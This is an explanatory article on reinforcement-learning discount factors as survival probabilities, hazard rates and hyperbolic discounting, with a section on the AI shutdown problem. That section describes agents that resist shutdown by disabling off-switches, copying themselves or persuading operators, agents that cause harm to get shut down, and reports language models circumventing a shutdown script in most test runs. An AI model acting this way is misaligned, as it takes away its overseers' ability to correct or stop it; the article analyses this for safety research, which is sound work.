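# Discounting as Survival Probability: What an Agent's Time Preference Implies about Shutdown

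## What are discount factors, hazard rates and the shutdown problem?

An agent discounts the future when it values a reward less the later it comes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, agents usually discount by multiplying a reward's value by the same number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This number is called the discount factor and is written γ (gamma).

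An agent that earns 1 unit of reward at every step and uses γ = 0.99 counts the unit it is about to receive in full, the next as 0.99, the one after that as about 0.98, and a unit 69 steps away as about a half. These weights could mean that the agent cares 1% less about a reward for each step it has to wait. They would be the same for an agent that cares about all steps equally but expects, at each step, a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off for good. This second agent gives half weight to a unit 69 steps away because it expects about an even chance of still running by then.

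Both readings are common. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give both, and their examples of the second include someone shutting down a robot, an engine failure and the death of an organism. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) does the same and adds the example of a cancelled contract. For many purposes it makes no difference which reading is right, but the proof that they agree requires conditions, most importantly that the agent's actions don't change the risk of termination. An agent able to disable its own off-switch breaks that condition. An impatient agent may then behave quite differently from one that merely expects an early end, and an overseer who knows only that γ = 0.99 can't tell which is running.

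### Rewards, policies and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some *state* (its battery charge is high or low) and chooses an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. It then receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 for a flat battery, because a person has to rescue the robot. A search on low charge may or may not drain the battery. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of such outcomes depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

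A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The agent that earns 1 at every step gets 1 now and faces the same prospect one step later, discounted once. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". If γ is read as a survival probability, an agent with γ = 0.99 has a 1% chance of ending at each step and collects, on average, 100 units before it ends.

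Engineers often add a discount factor just to keep the sum of rewards finite, a reason unrelated to impatience or danger. Without a γ below 1, an agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite sum of rewards, so the sums can't be used to tell which policy is better. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this account of γ unsatisfactory because it gives no insight into what the factor means, and offers the random lifetime of the process as a better one. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a γ that belongs to the description of the environment from one that someone added for convenience. A value of 0.99 in training code may therefore not reflect any view about how long the agent will last.

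Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate". Most economists would call it the discount *factor* and use "rate" for how quickly value falls over time, so a high factor means a low rate. In the economists' usage, which is clearer, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% per step.

### Survival functions and hazard rates

Explaining the second reading further requires two terms from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The *survival function*, s(t), is the probability that something lasts beyond time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard rate*, λ (lambda), is the probability that a survivor at a given moment will end within the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. Actuaries call it the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate.

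The hazard rate at a given age is measured only among those who have reached that age. Very few people die at 105, because very few live that long, but the hazard rate at 105 is extremely high.

When the hazard rate is constant, the survival function has a simple shape. Cut the time from 0 to t into n short intervals of length t/n. The chance of getting through any one of them is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through them all is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals become shorter and n grows, that product settles on

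s(t) = e^(−λt).

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, add that the exponential is the only survival function without memory. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that has already run for a thousand steps is as likely to survive the next ten as one that has just started. They also note that if a reward r becomes unavailable at some hazard rate, its value at delay t is s(t) times r, so the survival function is the discount function. With a constant hazard rate λ, each step of delay multiplies the value by e^(−λ), so γ = e^(−λ).

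A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a hazard rate of λ = −ln γ ≈ 0.01005, slightly above the 1% chance of ending per step. The two differ because a hazard rate is not a probability. It can exceed 1, in which case the agent will probably not last a whole step. The chance of ending within one step is 1 − e^(−λ), which for small hazards is so close to λ that people often treat the two as the same.

Real hazards can vary over time. In general, the probability of surviving to time t is e raised to minus the total hazard from 0 to t. Suppose a new machine has a hazard of 0.02 per step for its first 50 steps and 0.001 per step after that. Its chance of lasting 50 steps is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 100 is about 35%. Someone who discounts the machine's output by its chance of survival should value output at steps 50 and 100 almost equally, but output at step 1 far more. No single γ can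 reproduce that pattern. *Economic Model Predictive Control* accordingly presents ordinary discounting as only a coarse model of a finite lifetime.

The same paper gives the example of a controller that acts once an hour in a plant with a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so the matching γ is roughly 0.999998. The 0.99 above would imply that the plant is expected to fail within days. An engineer who uses 0.99 for this plant must therefore have a reason other than the risk of plant failure.

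### The shutdown problem

So far the end has been something that happens to the agent, like bad weather. The shutdown problem is about agents that can do something about it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, first posed it, for an agent with a button that makes it stop operating, and Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives it the form in which people now usually discuss it. The task is to design an agent that

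1. shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has almost the same three parts.

A program that does nothing satisfies the first two, so the difficulty is in satisfying all three at once. The difficulty also depends on what the agent knows and can do. Thornley's example of an easy case is MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and has no means of stopping them, so its goals do not affect whether they can. A more capable agent could disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or persuade its operators not to shut it down. It would usually have a reason to do so, because an agent with almost any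 goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate, as Soares and colleagues point out.

The second part includes the words "or cause" because of a problem Soares and colleagues found with the obvious fix, which is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the agent will accept some loss to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button itself might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this half of the requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is a reasonable point about catastrophes, but anyone who reasons from discounted rewards still needs both halves, because discounted rewards can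 favor either avoiding shutdown or seeking it. For example, an agent that expects to lose 1 unit per step has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99, so shutdown is an improvement if the agent counts everything after it as zero.

The agent's attitude to the future matters because shutdown takes away only later rewards. Suppose the earlier agent, which earns 1 per step, faces a button press that will take effect right after its next reward. It would lose 99 units of value at γ = 0.99, 9 at γ = 0.9, and nothing at γ = 0. The agent weighs this loss against the effort of blocking the button now. Thornley proves a general result in the same direction, that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

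Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind's interpretability team later found that the three models they tried stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that there is little evidence of a general tendency to resist shutdown, which seems right for these models, though none of them is recent any longer.

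*ShutdownMod* (2026), a newer method for turning recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests, only tests whether an agent complies once a request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. So the first part of the shutdown problem, complying with a request, is easier to test than the second, not manipulating whether the request is made. An agent's view of the future would matter most in the second part. A high resistance score is also weak evidence of patience, since a model may carry on because its instructions put the task first, without weighing later rewards.

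### An episode, an agent, a world

"The chance of ending" leaves open what ends, and writers on discounting have at least three things in mind.

The smallest thing that can end is a training *episode*, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. When an episode ends, the environment resets and the same agent starts the next one, changed only by anything it has learned. Where an episode ends is partly up to the designer. Sutton and Barto discuss a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The designer can give the agent a reward of 1 for every step without a fall and end the episode when the pole drops, or let the same task run forever, with discounting, and give a reward of −1 for each fall.

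The next kind of ending is the end of the *agent*, when someone stops it permanently and everything else continues. A can-collecting robot with a flat battery has shut down in the everyday sense, but only temporarily. A person recharges it, and it carries on after losing 3 units of reward. Such an interruption is a penalty within the agent's life and belongs with the rewards.

The largest is the end of a *world*. The nearest thing in the shutdown literature is existential catastrophe, which Thorstad, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. (The second half of that is not literally an end, though for someone who values those prospects it comes close.)

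The same formulas for the survival function and hazard rate apply to all three, but an agent should respond to each differently. Suppose an agent plants trees that will bear fruit in 69 steps, with a 1% risk per step. If the risk is to the world, the fruit is worth about half as much, because there is an even chance that nobody will be around to eat it. If the risk is only to the agent, the trees will bear fruit either way, so the agent has reason to discount the harvest only if it places no value on anything that happens after its own end. If the trees are in a training simulation and the risk is of a reset, the reset would destroy the trees but leave the agent working.

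### Splitting the discount factor

Since impatience and risk can both be present in one agent, it helps to have a symbol for each. Let ρ (rho) be *pure time preference*: the part of the discount factor that comes from caring less about later rewards as such, with no risk involved. Let p be the *shutdown probability*, the chance per step that someone permanently stops the agent. A reward one step later has to pass through both. The agent is still there to receive it with probability 1 − p, and cares about it ρ times as much as about a reward now. So

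γ = ρ(1 − p),

where γ is always the total, whatever it consists of. A patient agent is one with ρ close to 1. (Economists often use the same letter for a *rate* of time preference, where a high number means impatience. Here a high ρ means the opposite.) If the risk comes as a constant hazard rate, 1 − p is e^(−λ).

Here are three agents with the same γ:

| Agent | ρ | p | γ | γ if the risk went away |
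|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, expects to run forever | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fully patient, expects a 1% risk per step | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| A little of each | 0.995 | about 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

As long as p doesn't change, all three assign the same value to any stream of rewards that ends when they do. The last column shows how much they differ despite this.

The formula treats p as a fixed number, but Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. Some researchers therefore keep the two factors separate. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ordinary γ and a separate probability of continuing that can differ for each state-action pair.

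## When is discounting the same as a chance of ending?

The equivalence is easiest to prove by comparing two agents that follow the same policy in the same environment. The first runs forever and discounts by γ. The second doesn't discount, but after each reward it has a 1 − γ chance of ending, after which it gets no more rewards.

1. The second agent collects R₁ for certain. It collects R₂ only if it survives once, which has probability γ, and R₃ only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². In general it is still running when the nth reward arrives with probability γⁿ⁻¹.
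2. The chance of ending has nothing to do with what happens in the environment. The nth reward therefore adds γⁿ⁻¹ times its expected size to the second agent's expected total.
3. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another. (They do here, since an agent that misses R₂ also misses R₃.) The second agent's expected total is therefore R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where each R stands for an expected size.

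That is also the first agent's value. The rewards need to be bounded so that the infinite sum converges, but they can be random and can be positive or negative.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, prove the same thing by putting the risk into the environment. They multiply every transition probability by e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate. Suppose that a can-collecting robot that searches on a high charge stays on a high charge with probability 0.7 and drops to a low one with probability 0.3. At γ = 0.99 these become 0.693 and 0.297. They now add up to 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the chance that the robot ends. A path through the environment with t transitions picks up t of these factors, so its probability shrinks by e^(−λt), which is γᵗ, whichever path it is. An undiscounted sum with the shrunken probabilities therefore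 equals a discounted sum with the original ones. In symbols,

Q(no hazard, discount γᵗ) = Q(hazard −ln γ, no discount) for every policy, state and action,

where Q is the value of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on.

Because the theorem holds for every policy, the two agents agree on how good or bad each policy is, not just on which is best. They therefore make the same choice from any set of policies, including one that leaves out the best.

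Fedus and colleagues conclude that discounting can prepare an agent for risks that were absent in training. An agent that learned with γ = 0.99 in a simulator where runs never end has the right values for a world with a 1% risk of ending at each step. But if the simulator already ends 1% of runs at each step, adding γ = 0.99 makes the total factor 0.9801, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of about 50 steps instead of 100.

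### How long such an agent lasts

If an agent earns 1 unit per step, its total reward equals the number of steps it lasts. Its mean lifetime in steps therefore equals its value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

The median lifetime, the point at which γⁿ falls to a half, is much lower, at about 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a 63% chance of ending by its 100th step and about a 1% chance of lasting more than 458 steps. Its most likely lifetime is one step, because the chance of ending right after the first reward is 1% and the chance of ending at any particular later step is smaller.

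An agent still values rewards beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps, even though people often call that number its "horizon". At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but if the agent earns the same reward at every step, about 37% of its value comes from after step 100.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the hazard is constant and that the agent knows it. No single γ can match a hazard that changes with time, like that of the machine that is fragile when new. Ignorance has a similar effect. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% per step and that there is no risk at all. Its chance of surviving the first step is 95%, which suggests γ = 0.95. But its chance of surviving 50 steps is just over 50%, while 0.95⁵⁰ is under 8%. (Under one particular kind of uncertainty the result is hyperbolic discounting.)

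The risk must also not depend on what the agent does. Suppose a delivery robot can use a fast road, where it earns 2 per step and has a 10% chance of a fatal crash at each step, or a slow road, where it earns 1 per step with a 1% chance. Its expected total is 20 on the fast road and 100 on the slow one. If an engineer leaves the crashes out of the simulator and discounts by 0.99 instead, the totals become 200 and 100, and the robot will learn to take the fast road. Step 2 of the proof fails here because survival depends on the policy, and it fails for the same reason when an agent can disable its own off-switch.

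The proof also assumes that the agent gets zero reward after it ends, so it doesn't cover a tree-planting agent that cares about the harvest even if it is no longer running by then. But if the agent receives a fixed bonus of 5 when it ends, whatever it did before, the ranking of policies stays the same as long as the agent can't change its risk of ending. Every policy gains exactly 5, because an agent with a constant risk is certain to end at some point.

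The last assumption is risk neutrality, meaning that the agent cares only about the average total and not about the spread around it. At γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted sum is exactly 10. If an agent doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of ending after each step, its total is random, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √0.9/0.1, or about 9.5. Suppose each agent is offered 8 units at once in exchange for all its present and later rewards. The agent that discounts will refuse, since its stream is worth 10 and involves no risk. The agent that may end has a 52% chance of collecting fewer than 8 units if it refuses, so it may well accept if it dislikes risk, even though both agents have the same γ and the same expected total.

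### Shapley, Yaari, and Sutton and Barto

The connection is older than reinforcement learning. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied two-player games played in steps, where the players' moves determine both the payoff and the odds of each next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game and credit Shapley with proving that such a game has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's rule depends only on the present state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out that Shapley assumed play ends with probability 1. Some such assumption is needed because the total payoff of an endless game could be infinite.

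In Shapley's games, the chance of stopping can depend on the state and on both players' moves. If it is the same number s at every step, the expected total payoff equals the expected discounted payoff of an endless game with a discount factor of 1 − s. Constant discounting is therefore a special case of Shapley's model, which starts with the risk of ending, whereas most people in reinforcement learning start with γ and add the risk as an interpretation.

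The usual starting point in economics is Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which considers a person who has to plan spending without knowing when they will die. Yaari multiplies the benefit from spending at each age by two factors, the probability of being alive at that age and a subjective discount for delay. These correspond to (1 − p) and ρ in γ = ρ(1 − p). Other economists have dropped the second factor. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, for example, future enjoyment is discounted only by the survival probabilities.

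The second factor affects which gambles on length of life the person accepts. Suppose every year of life is equally good. With survival probabilities alone, the value of a life is proportional to its expected length, so the person is indifferent between 40 years for certain and an even chance of 20 or 60. Someone who also discounts each year by 1% prefers the certain 40 years, which are worth 33.1 to them, compared with 31.7 for the gamble. The years between 40 and 60 come later, so they count for less than the years between 20 and 40. An observer can therefore tell impatience from mortality risk if the person gets to choose among lifetimes.

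Sutton and Barto add a third way to look at it in their textbook, as *partial termination*. The discounted sum can be rearranged as

(1 − γ)[R₁ + γ(R₁ + R₂) + γ²(R₁ + R₂ + R₃) + …].

R₁ appears in every bracket, R₂ in all but one, and so on, so the total weights on successive rewards are 1, γ, γ², as before. At γ = 0.9, the process stops after one reward "to the degree" of 10%, after two rewards to the degree of 9%, and after three to the degree of 8.1%. These percentages are the chances of each lifetime in the survival reading, but here nothing is random, and the same run counts partly toward every possible length.

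Sutton and Barto treat discounting as partial termination when learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. The standard method multiplies together one correction for each step of the run, and the product can vary wildly. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so in a run of 100 steps, 99 of these corrections only add noise. Sutton and Barto use partial termination to work out which corrections each reward needs, whether or not anything could really end.

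### Discount factors that vary with state and action

If the risk of ending varies from state to state, the obvious fix is to let γ vary too. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) makes it a function γ(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state. The weight on a reward is then the product of the discount factors for the transitions before it. An episode ends at a transition with γ = 0. Later rewards don't count toward that episode, so the next one can begin immediately.

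The discount can still be read as a survival probability in this setting. White's example is an *option*, a small policy for a subtask that stops with probability β(s′) on reaching state s′. Its discount is 1 − β(s′), the probability that it continues. The same change would fix the delivery robot example, with a discount of 0.9 for the fast road and 0.99 for the slow one.

White also shows how sensitive behavior is to where the designer puts the low factors. The test is a simulated taxi on a grid that has to collect a passenger and drop them off. Each step costs 1 and each turn costs slightly more, with the cost of a turn doubled while the passenger is on board. White tried three ways to mark the pickup as the end of a subtask:

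- With a factor of 0.1 on the pickup itself and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi approached the passenger from a direction that saved turns later. The whole trip cost 7.7.
- With a factor of 0 on the pickup, it saved turns on the way to the passenger and paid for more of them afterwards, since nothing after the pickup counted. The trip cost 8.
- With a factor of 0 on being at the pickup point with a passenger on board, the taxi never delivered anyone. It drove out of the pickup point and back in again, because each return cut off all its future costs.

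In the third version, the designer had accidentally given the taxi a way to "end" at any time, and ending was attractive because its rewards were negative. An agent that seeks its own shutdown to escape future losses has the same incentive. The first version shows that not every discount factor represents a risk of ending. Read as a survival probability, its discount of 0.1 would mean that the taxi had a 90% chance of ceasing to exist when a passenger got in, but White chose 0.1 to make the taxi take some account of the rest of the trip.

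*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives variable discounting from seven axioms of rational choice. Four are the standard ones for choice under uncertainty. The other three require the agent to ignore differences between plans that could never show up in behavior, to rank plans the same way just before and just after it acts, and to give less and less weight to what happens in the very distant future. Under these axioms, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus Γ(s, a) times the expected value of what follows, where Γ is a discount factor that can depend on the state and action. The axioms allow Γ to be 1 or more at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

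A survival probability can't exceed 1. An agent with Γ = 1.05 at one step and 0.9 at the next discounts over the two steps together, since the product is 0.945, but no risk of ending could make it care more about the next step than about this one. If Pitis is right, some rational preferences can't be explained by a chance of ending. Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein concluded instead that the factor must not exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of states and actions has a finite value, but if Γ is above 1 for some action, the value of repeating that action forever grows without limit. Pitis objects that many such sequences are impossible. A chess player, for example, doesn't need a preference about opening with the same pawn move over and over. This seems a good reply for chess, but a weaker one in an environment where the agent really can repeat the action forever.

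In Pitis's Cliff Example, a walker travels forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a value of 100, staying on the middle one 0 and staying on the high one 50. No fixed γ with one state for each path reproduces these values together with plausible values for the mixed routes. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ, some set of rewards gives the best policy its correct value. The agreement fails for other policies, whereas the equivalence between discounting and a constant risk of ending holds for every policy.

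### A 0.1% chance per year

The *Stern Review* (2006), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, is the best-known example of a discount rate chosen as a probability of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they live later. He still discounted future wellbeing by 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct. In the notation used for agents, ρ is 1 and p is 0.001.

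If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, and its chance of extinction is 9.5%. Its mean remaining lifetime is 1,000 years and the median is 693. A discount rate of 1% a year, interpreted as a chance of extinction, would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Few economists who use such a rate believe extinction is that likely, so most of them must be discounting because of impatience or for some other reason.

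Stern's 0.1% rate applies to wellbeing. He discounted money faster because he expected later generations to be richer, so an extra pound would do less for them.

Assuming zero reward after the end is more natural here than for a single agent, since human wellbeing stops if humanity does. The assumption that the risk is independent of policy is less secure. A policy that halved the yearly risk to 0.05% would double the mean remaining lifetime to 2,000 years, and a calculation that used 0.1% for every policy would omit that benefit.

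### Random endings and shrinking payoffs in the laboratory

Economists who study repeated games in the laboratory can't run them forever, so they usually end them at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, which corresponds to γ. This imitates discounting only if the players respond to the risk of the game ending as the proof assumes.

In experimental games that end at random, whether discounting is equivalent to a chance of ending depends on how players are paid. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* compares three methods. If players receive the sum of their payoffs from all rounds, the equivalence requires risk neutrality. If they receive only the last round's payoff, it also holds for other attitudes to risk, because the nth round is the last with probability (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹, so the expected benefit is a discounted sum however the player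 values money. Paying for one round drawn at random makes players favor the present more than δ implies, because an early round can be drawn in a short or a long game, but a later round can be drawn only in a long one. At δ = 0.75, the second round is only 46% as likely to be paid as the first, instead of 75%. In the experiments, payment for all rounds seemed to be the best at getting people to think ahead, although its theoretical guarantee is weaker than that of last-round payment.

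Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested whether people treat a less valuable future like an uncertain one. Their 192 students at New York University played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. δ was 0.75 throughout. In the first 12 matches, theory allows lasting cooperation for any δ above 0.29. In the last six, the reward for mutual cooperation was smaller and the threshold was 0.86, so steady mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. Each student played under one of four methods:

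| Method | Average rounds per match | First-round cooperation, matches 1–12 | First-round cooperation, matches 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending after every round | 4.5 | 75% | 20% |
| Four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then random endings | 7.5 | 53% | 25% |
| Random endings, but players learn of them only after each block of four rounds | 6.1 | 61% | 18% |
| Four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then one final choice that stands in for the rest of the game | 5 | 68% | 18% |

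Cooperation collapsed under all four methods when theory predicted it would. But cooperation levels in the first part differed, and the gap between 75% and 53% is large for two games that are theoretically equivalent for a risk-neutral player. Fréchette and Yuksel also estimated that 46% of people used a strategy that begins with defection when shrinking payoffs were followed by random endings, against 18% with random endings alone, though this difference was only weakly significant.

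The last method failed in another way. Experienced players largely ignored what had happened earlier in the match when they made their final choice, so nobody had a reason to cooperate for a later reward. Cooperation fell over the first four rounds, much as it does in games with a known last round.

None of this contradicts the proof, because a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria when δ is high enough, and the proof doesn't determine which one people will settle on. We also can't conclude from the experiment that discounting itself caused the gap, because none of the four methods used discounting alone and the matches with shrinking payoffs lasted longer. Each method was also tested in only three sessions. A later experiment, *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021), used three methods to run a small economy with money and found similar behavior under all of them. The difference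 that Fréchette and Yuksel found may therefore be specific to games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player's best move depends on how much they trust the other to cooperate.

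## How does uncertainty about the hazard produce hyperbolic discounting?

An agent that knows its hazard rate discounts exponentially, so each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. Humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons mostly do something else in experiments. The value they place on a reward falls steeply over short delays and then more and more slowly. *Hyperbolic discounting* fits this pattern better. It values a reward at delay t by

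1/(1 + kt),

where k is a positive number that sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a reward is worth a half after one step, a third after two and a quarter after three. Exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 also gives a half after one step, but then a quarter and an eighth.

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that an agent with no impatience should discount hyperbolically if its hazard rate is constant but unknown and its uncertainty about that rate has a particular form.

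### Sozou's derivation

Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant throughout the agent's life, but the agent doesn't know its value. The agent's *hazard prior* is its probability distribution over λ. Sozou uses an exponential prior with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so higher hazards are less likely. If k = 0.05 per step, the agent assigns an 18% probability to a hazard below 0.01 and a 14% probability to one above 0.1.

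1. If the agent knew λ, its chance of surviving to time t would be e^(−λt).
2. Since it doesn't, it has to average this chance over every possible λ, weighted by the prior:
 s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ.
3. The two exponentials combine into one:
 s(t) = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ.
4. The integral of e^(−aλ) from zero to infinity is 1/a. Here a is 1/k + t, so
 s(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

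If a risk-neutral agent gets nothing after it ends, its discount function is its survival function, so under Sozou's prior over the hazard it discounts hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues extend this result from single rewards to policies, showing that every policy has the same value under hyperbolic discounting with no hazard as under no discounting with a hazard drawn from Sozou's prior, as long as the sums are finite.

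### Why the average hazard falls with delay

The hazard rate that belongs to a survival function is −s′(t)/s(t). For the hyperbola this is

k/(1 + kt).

With k = 0.05, the discount rate starts at 0.05, halves to 0.025 by step 20, and falls to about 0.008 by step 100. This decline looks odd because the derivation assumed that λ never changes.

Suppose a company runs 300 agents, 100 under each of three operators, and the operators shut agents down at constant hazard rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per step. The average hazard is 0.02 at first. After 100 steps, about 37 of the first operator's agents are still running, 14 of the second's and 5 of the third's. The average hazard among the remaining agents has fallen to 0.014 because two thirds of them now belong to the first operator. After 200 steps it is 0.0115. An agent that doesn't know which operator it has should apply the same reasoning to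 its own future and conclude that, if it is still running at step 200, it probably has the first operator.

*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) uses the same three rates to illustrate a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. When someone is unsure which of several constant rates applies, the effective discount rate falls steadily towards the lowest. Sozou's prior includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero, so the effective rate falls towards zero.

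The average hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of the hazard among the survivors. If the agent is certain of its hazard, the variance is zero and the discount rate stays constant. Since a variance is never negative, uncertainty about a constant hazard cannot make the discount rate rise with delay, which rules out some discount functions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of bounded planning, in which rewards count fully up to step n and not at all afterwards. This function would suit an agent that knows exactly when it will end, but no prior over constant hazards produces it.

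The hazard's persistence also matters. If the company reassigned every agent to a random operator at each step, surviving one step would give no evidence about the hazard at the next. An agent that drew a new hazard from Sozou's prior at every step, with k = 0.05, would have the same 95.2% chance of surviving each one, so it would discount exponentially even though it was uncertain about each draw.

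### Other priors

Step 2 of the derivation works for any prior. The agent averages e^(−λt) over its possible hazards, and the result is its discount function. Mathematicians call this average the *Laplace transform* of the prior. Here are five priors that all have a mean hazard of k:

| Hazard prior | Discount function | Weight at delay 10, k = 0.05 | Weight at delay 100, k = 0.05 | Average hazard after 100 steps |
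|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (the hazard is certainly k) | e^(−kt) | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | (1 + kt/2)^(−2) | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2k | (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt) | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Gamma, shape ½ | (1 + 2kt)^(−½) | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

A gamma prior over the hazard rate, with adjustable shape n and mean k, gives the discount function (1 + kt/n)^(−n). When n = 1, the prior is Sozou's exponential. As n grows, the prior narrows around its mean, and Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) point out in *Why wait?* that the discount function approaches an exponential.

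At delay 10 the five weights are fairly close, because survival over short delays depends mostly on the mean hazard. At delay 100 the hyperbolic weight is about 25 times the weight for a known hazard with the same mean. Nearly all of the difference comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Sozou's prior gives only a 33% chance that the hazard is below 0.02, but these cases account for 91% of the survival probability at delay 100.

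At very long delays, the weight depends on how much probability the prior puts on hazards close to zero. The exponential prior has twice the density of the uniform one near zero, and at delay 1,000 it gives about twice the weight, 0.020 against 0.010. An agent that is certain its hazard is at least 0.01 can't keep discounting hyperbolically at long delays, because its discount rate never falls below 0.01.

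An agent may also be unsure about k. Anchugina and colleagues prove that its discounting of the far future then approaches a hyperbola whose k is the harmonic mean of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If k is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, the harmonic mean is about 0.0164. All three values affect how the agent discounts the far future, whereas if it were unsure which of three constant hazards it faced, only the lowest would.

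Under Sozou's prior with k = 0.05, the median lifetime is 20 steps, but the mean is infinite because the few agents with tiny hazards last so long. An agent that earns 1 per step collects about 79 units on average if its task stops after 1,000 steps and about 217 if it stops after a million, and the total grows without limit as the task gets longer. Schultheis and colleagues prove that under a gamma prior, bounded rewards guarantee a finite value only if the shape is above 1. Sozou's prior has a shape of exactly 1, so it doesn't meet this condition. Engineers often use γ to keep the total finite, but hyperbolic discounting doesn't guarantee that. Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks that end.

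### Hyperbolic values from exponential learners

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of the present state as the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so an agent can improve its estimate after every step without waiting for the run to end. This works because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the first step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 1/2, the second by 2/3 and the third by 3/4, so there is no single factor to use.

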